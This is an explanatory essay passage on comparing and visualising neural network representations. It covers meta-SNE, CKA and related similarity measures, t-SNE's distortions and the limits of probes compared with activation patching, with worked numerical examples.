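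### Meta-SNE

Training the same network twice gives two different representations, because training usually starts from random weights. Olah wanted a way to compare many of them at once. Comparing the neuron values directly doesn't work, since two networks may have learned the same thing with their neurons in a different order, or with the whole representation rotated or flipped. None of these changes affects the distances between inputs, so Olah compares the distances instead. His method has four steps:

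1. Run the same inputs through every network.
2. For each representation, calculate the distance between every pair of inputs and put the results in a distance matrix.
3. Flatten each matrix by writing its rows one after another as a single long list.
4. Treat each list as a point and map the points with t-SNE.

Each dot on the resulting map is an entire representation. Geoffrey Hinton named this use of t-SNE "meta-SNE", though other dimensionality reduction methods work too.

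Suppose a layer has two neurons and places three inputs, A, B and C, at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4). The distances are 3 from A to B, 4 from A to C and 5 from B to C. The flattened matrix is

(0, 3, 4, 3, 0, 5, 4, 5, 0)

A quarter turn moves the inputs to (0,0), (0,3) and (−4,0). The distances between them are still 3, 4 and 5, so the list doesn't change, as Olah intended.

Doubling every value instead gives distances of 6, 8 and 10. The inputs have the same arrangement, but the new list is 10 away from the original. A layer that places the inputs at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3) makes C, rather than B, the nearest neighbour of A, yet its list is only 2 away from the original. Meta-SNE as Olah describes it therefore treats a change of scale as a difference, and in this example as a much larger one than a change of neighbours.

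This conflicts with Olah's reading of the map, in which the distance between two representations reflects how much they disagree about which inputs are similar. Differences of scale are likely in practice. ReLU values can exceed 1, unlike sigmoid values, and duplicating every neuron in a layer multiplies all the distances by √2. Dividing each matrix by its average distance would solve the problem, but Olah doesn't describe doing this. He does suggest, in a footnote, transforming the distances to exaggerate the contrast between inputs that are close together and those that aren't.

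Olah imagines watching a network move across the map as it trains. It would be a good sign if its first layer passed through the same place as a successful earlier model's. If it drifted towards networks whose learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) had been too high, the researcher could lower the rate. These are proposals, and Olah reports no discovery made with meta-SNE.

### Other ways to compare networks

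Neuroscientists had already developed almost the same method. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to compare brain activity with computer models, although nobody knew which part of a model corresponded to which part of the brain. They calculated a matrix of dissimilarities between images for each of two visual areas of the brain and for each of a range of models, then mapped the matrices with multidimensional scaling. Olah says in a footnote that he had heard of similar techniques in neuroscience.

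As *Representational geometry* explains, researchers in this tradition often compare two matrices by their correlation, which ignores overall scale. In the example above, the distances 3, 4, 5 and 6, 8, 10 have a correlation of exactly 1, while 3, 4, 5 and 4, 3, 5 have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation therefore sensibly treats doubling every distance as a smaller change than swapping two of them.

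In *SVCCA* (2017), Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues described each neuron by its values across the whole dataset and kept the combinations of neurons that account for 99% of a layer's variance. They then stretched and rotated two layers to match as closely as possible, and averaged the correlations between the matched directions. When they compared layers during training with their final versions, they found that layers near the input generally settled first. Olah had hoped to make this kind of discovery by watching networks train, though this one came from a table of similarity scores rather than a map of representations.

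Allowing so much stretching has a cost. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that a measure which ignores every reversible linear change can't tell two layers apart if both have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They argue that a measure should ignore rotation and overall scale but nothing more. Their own measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), meets this condition. If X and Y are tables of neuron values for the same inputs, with each neuron's average subtracted, the linear version is

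CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Doubling X multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so the score doesn't change.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same design from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, and the best version of SVCCA 15.1%. Without the denominator that corrects for scale, linear CKA's formula was right only 22.2% of the time. This uncorrected measure is different from meta-SNE, but the result shows how badly scale can distort a comparison. CKA's advantage was specific to this type of network, and every measure did reasonably well on Transformers, the design behind modern language models.

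Recent work has also questioned whether distances are the right thing to compare. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise simply because networks are wider or deeper. The paper corrects for this by shuffling which input in one network is paired with which in the other, and counting only similarity above the shuffled level. After the correction, vision and language models still matched on which inputs are near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the match in which inputs are related extends beyond near neighbours, and weakens as the comparison requires distances to match more closely.

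Distances still carry some information, at least among networks of the same kind. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that the distance patterns of 17 language models agree far more than expected by chance, with average scores of 0.71 within a model family and 0.53 across families. But Olah's footnoted suggestion to exaggerate the contrast between inputs that are close and those that aren't now looks better than the basic method.

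*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) is the closest thing to Olah's map of networks, but it doesn't use hidden layers. It describes each of 1,018 language models by the probabilities the model assigns to 10,000 fixed texts, then maps the models with t-SNE. Models of the same type tend to cluster, and those specialized in programming occupy a compact region. Because the texts are the same for every model, the models can be compared without matching their neurons. After a simple adjustment, the squared distance between two models' lists of probabilities approximates a standard measure of how differently they predict text, so distance has a definite meaning before t-SNE distorts it. But two models can arrive at similar probabilities through different internal processes, so this map can't show whether models with comparable results work similarly inside, which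 was Olah's question.

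## How far can a map be trusted as evidence about a network?

A map that shows clear clusters in a hidden layer may have distorted the representation. Even if the map is accurate, the network may not use the information it shows.

### What t-SNE does to simple data

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson studied the distortions using artificial data whose true shape they knew. They published it in Distill, an online machine learning journal, and thanked Olah and the software engineer Shan Carter for creating the journal.

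In one test, two clusters on a plane looked about the same size on the t-SNE maps, although one was ten times as spread out as the other. t-SNE gives each point a wider bell curve where its neighbours are farther away. If every distance in a cluster is ten times as large, the bell curves are ten times as wide, and the probabilities stay the same.

Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. The researchers made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the map showed this fairly well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced the spacing. With real data, we don't know the true arrangement, so we can't tune the perplexity to match it.

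t-SNE can also show clusters where there are none. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single bell-curve distribution in 100 dimensions, and at perplexity 2 the map showed dramatic clumps. That setting is below the usual range of 5 to 50. At perplexity 30 the points spread out almost evenly, which is accurate, because random points in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart.

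Olah had already given some of these warnings. He writes in *Visualizing Representations* that the axes and units of a t-SNE map mean little and that only closeness is really meaningful, so gaps can't be interpreted. *Visualizing MNIST* warns about local minima and badly chosen settings. But he doesn't mention clumps in random data. He says a map without labels shows at best that the data "probably isn't random", but even that conclusion is unsafe at perplexity 2. Neither essay gives the perplexity of its maps.

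Olah's main findings hold up fairly well under these tests. The grouping of sentences by first word depends on which sentences are neighbours, not on the sizes of clusters or the gaps between them. His remark that sports takes up much of the Wikipedia map depends on area, but t-SNE evens out density, so a large area probably means many articles, which is how he read it.

### The same map from strong and weak clusters

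Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that even a perfectly clustered map doesn't reveal how well separated the clusters are in the data. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

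and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that barely differ.

Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any dataset with a positive score, there is another with an arbitrarily small fraction of that score for which t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps at every perplexity.

The proof relies on adding the same constant C to every squared distance. In t-SNE's formula for neighbour probabilities, the term for two points at distance D then becomes

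exp(−(D² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−D²/2σ²)

The factor exp(−C/2σ²) now multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities are unchanged, so the search for the right perplexity finds the same widths and t-SNE solves the same problem as before.

Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4, and the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. Their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.015, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015. But the map stays the same, because at a width of 1, t-SNE still makes a point from the same cluster about 4.5 times as likely a neighbour as a point from another cluster.

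An easy way to construct such data is to give each point an extra dimension of its own and move it √(C/2) along that dimension. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Random noise in many dimensions has a similar effect, because it pushes all pairs of points apart by roughly equal amounts. t-SNE cancels this added distance, which can be useful, but multidimensional scaling does not. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two groups in up to 4,000 dimensions, where all the distances were nearly equal, and t-SNE still showed the two groups.

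The order of neighbours also stays the same, since adding a constant to two distances doesn't change which is larger. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 cells. They built a second dataset in which the clusters were much weaker but every cell kept its neighbours in the same order, and its map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's.

This matters for anyone who compares t-SNE maps of different layers, because wider gaps in a later layer's map aren't evidence that the layer separates the classes better. A change in which points are neighbours could be evidence of that. The proof doesn't apply directly to Olah's own comparison of the MNIST input with the hidden layer, because he used nearest-neighbour graphs.

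Bergam and colleagues also prove that nearly identical datasets can give completely different maps. In one experiment, they placed 400 points in two groups in 2,000 dimensions, then added a single point at the average position. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA map. Adding 220 points to a language model's representations of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the map's silhouette score. The researchers chose the added points to disrupt the maps, so maps of ordinary data may be more reliable.

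t-SNE also hides outliers, because every point must have some neighbours, however distant, and they pull it in. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other users, while t-SNE mixed them in. Someone looking for the few inputs that a network treats unlike all the rest should probably start with PCA.

Common alternatives don't avoid the problem of cluster strength. Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact cancellation, but datasets with very different separations still gave similar maps. UMAP also produced much the same clusters for the cells and their weakened copy, though in different positions.

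### Can a flat map keep neighbours together?

Even when t-SNE starts with the right neighbours, it may be impossible to keep them all together in two dimensions. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) treats a dataset as a graph that links each point to its neighbours. In the strict version of the paper's requirement, linked points must be less than some distance r apart in the map, and unlinked points must be at least r apart.

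If points count as neighbours when they lie within a distance r, a plane cannot show a point with six neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. All six would have to lie within r of the central point but more than r from one another, and only five can fit. The average point that spoiled the t-SNE map had hundreds of neighbours.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all graphs on n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep linked points closer together than unlinked ones grows at least in proportion to log n, so no fixed number is enough as the data grow. This holds even if some exceptions are allowed. The growth is only slightly slower when every point has the same small number of neighbours, and clear clusters don't generally remove the problem.

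"Almost all graphs" counts every possible pattern of links equally, but real data are not random patterns. Points along a chain or around a ring, for example, fit easily on a plane. The theorem also guarantees only that a map will get some neighbours wrong, which could be a few or most of them. We have to compare each map with its data to find out how many.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

De Bodt and colleagues accept that every map distorts, but defend maps as a way to explore. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". A map can suggest a new hypothesis, which researchers can then test by other means. In their own work, maps revealed unexpected clusters of retracted papers. Maps can also reveal wrong labels and duplicated samples.

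This defence comes with strict conditions. The reviewers advise against running further analysis on the positions in a two-dimensional map or using a map to support definitive statements about the data. Researchers often don't follow this advice. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use maps to confirm expectations and to generate new hypotheses, and that misreadings are common.

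t-SNE also has mathematical support. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that it shows clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. This is compatible with their own result, because the proofs don't imply that a clustered map must come from strongly clustered data. But real data may not meet the conditions of those proofs, and some well-clustered datasets don't look clustered on a t-SNE map.

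Olah's translation finding would be easy to check. A researcher could find the ten nearest sentences to each sentence in the network's original lists of numbers, count how many share its first word, and compare that share with chance. Olah reports no such count, but a share well above chance would show that t-SNE didn't create the pattern.

### Information that the network doesn't use

Even a confirmed pattern doesn't explain how the network works. Researchers often test what a layer contains with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the layer's values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that an accurate probe shows the information is present. But that information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. A map whose colours form clean clusters is an informal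 kind of probe, so the same limit applies.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that receives three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden neurons have the values i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output copies the middle neuron. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first neuron, but changing that neuron from 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9.

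To test whether a network uses some information, researchers can change its internal values and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some of the values from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of values, called a token, for each patch at each layer. It also has a classification token, which gathers information about the whole image.

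In one experiment, researchers gave a network an image with two shapes and the same image with one shape removed. They then took the token for the shape that remained and copied it from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although probes could read the count only poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes read the count from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the classification token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

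A map of the final-layer shape tokens might therefore separate the counts well and draw attention to tokens that no longer matter. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 sets of images, but studied only one small network on artificial pictures. They suggest that the network moves the count from the shape tokens to the classification token in the middle layers, but call this explanation preliminary.

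In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found a less complete mismatch in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, and used an existing probe for truth. They then broke a layer's values down into 16,384 features, only some of which are active at once, and removed small sets of them.

Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. The larger effect isn't surprising, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output. The 6% is more informative because it shows that features can matter a great deal to a probe and only a little to the model.

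Researchers need both kinds of test because changing activations has limits too. Huang and Chang note that patching shows which tokens influence the answer but not what information they carry.

The translation network uses its representation of the English sentence, but it isn't clear what the first-word grouping does. A researcher could test this by changing only the part of the representation that varies with the first word. If only the start of the French sentence changed, that would support Olah's suggestion that the network emphasizes the information it will use next. If the whole translation changed, the grouping would have a broader role.

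### From maps to mechanisms

Olah's later work combines maps with other tools. In 2019, he, Carter and others introduced activation atlases, which show what an image network responds to at a given layer. According to Carter's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), they ran a million images through a network and recorded the layer's values at one random location in each image. They used UMAP to arrange these records on a plane, laid a grid over it, averaged the records in each cell, and generated a picture to represent each average.

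The pictures show what each part of the map stands for, unlike the dots in Olah's earlier maps. In the 2019 Distill article of the same title, each cell is also labeled with the class it most supports, based on an approximation of its effect on the network's output. An ordinary map shows only which inputs are alike. But the cells still depend on UMAP, and if it puts unlike records in one cell, their average may not resemble anything the network produced.

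The atlas for "great white shark" contained water and fins, but also something that looked like a baseball. This suggested that the network confused the red stitching on a baseball with a shark's open mouth. The researchers pasted part of a baseball onto a photograph that the network had classified as a grey whale, and its answer changed to great white shark.

De Bodt and colleagues want people to use maps this way, following up a surprise on the map with a separate test. Here, the test confirms that a baseball can push the network towards "shark", but not that the stitching is responsible. Establishing that would require changing the stitching alone.

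By 2020, Olah wanted to explain the computation itself. His slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describe reverse engineering a network as understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them. His maps of inputs can't be used for the second step because they don't contain the weights. t-SNE's axes don't correspond to neurons either, so a position on the map can't be traced through the weights to the next layer. His 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* is about finding the right units for describing a network.

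Bergam and colleagues still list language model interpretability among the fields that use t-SNE. In several recent papers, however, the main evidence comes from other methods. Huang and Chang rely on probes and patching and draw no map of activations, while Gröger and colleagues use similarity scores to compare networks. The 2025 map of 1,018 language models uses t-SNE, but only to give an overview of distances its makers had already defined and calculated.
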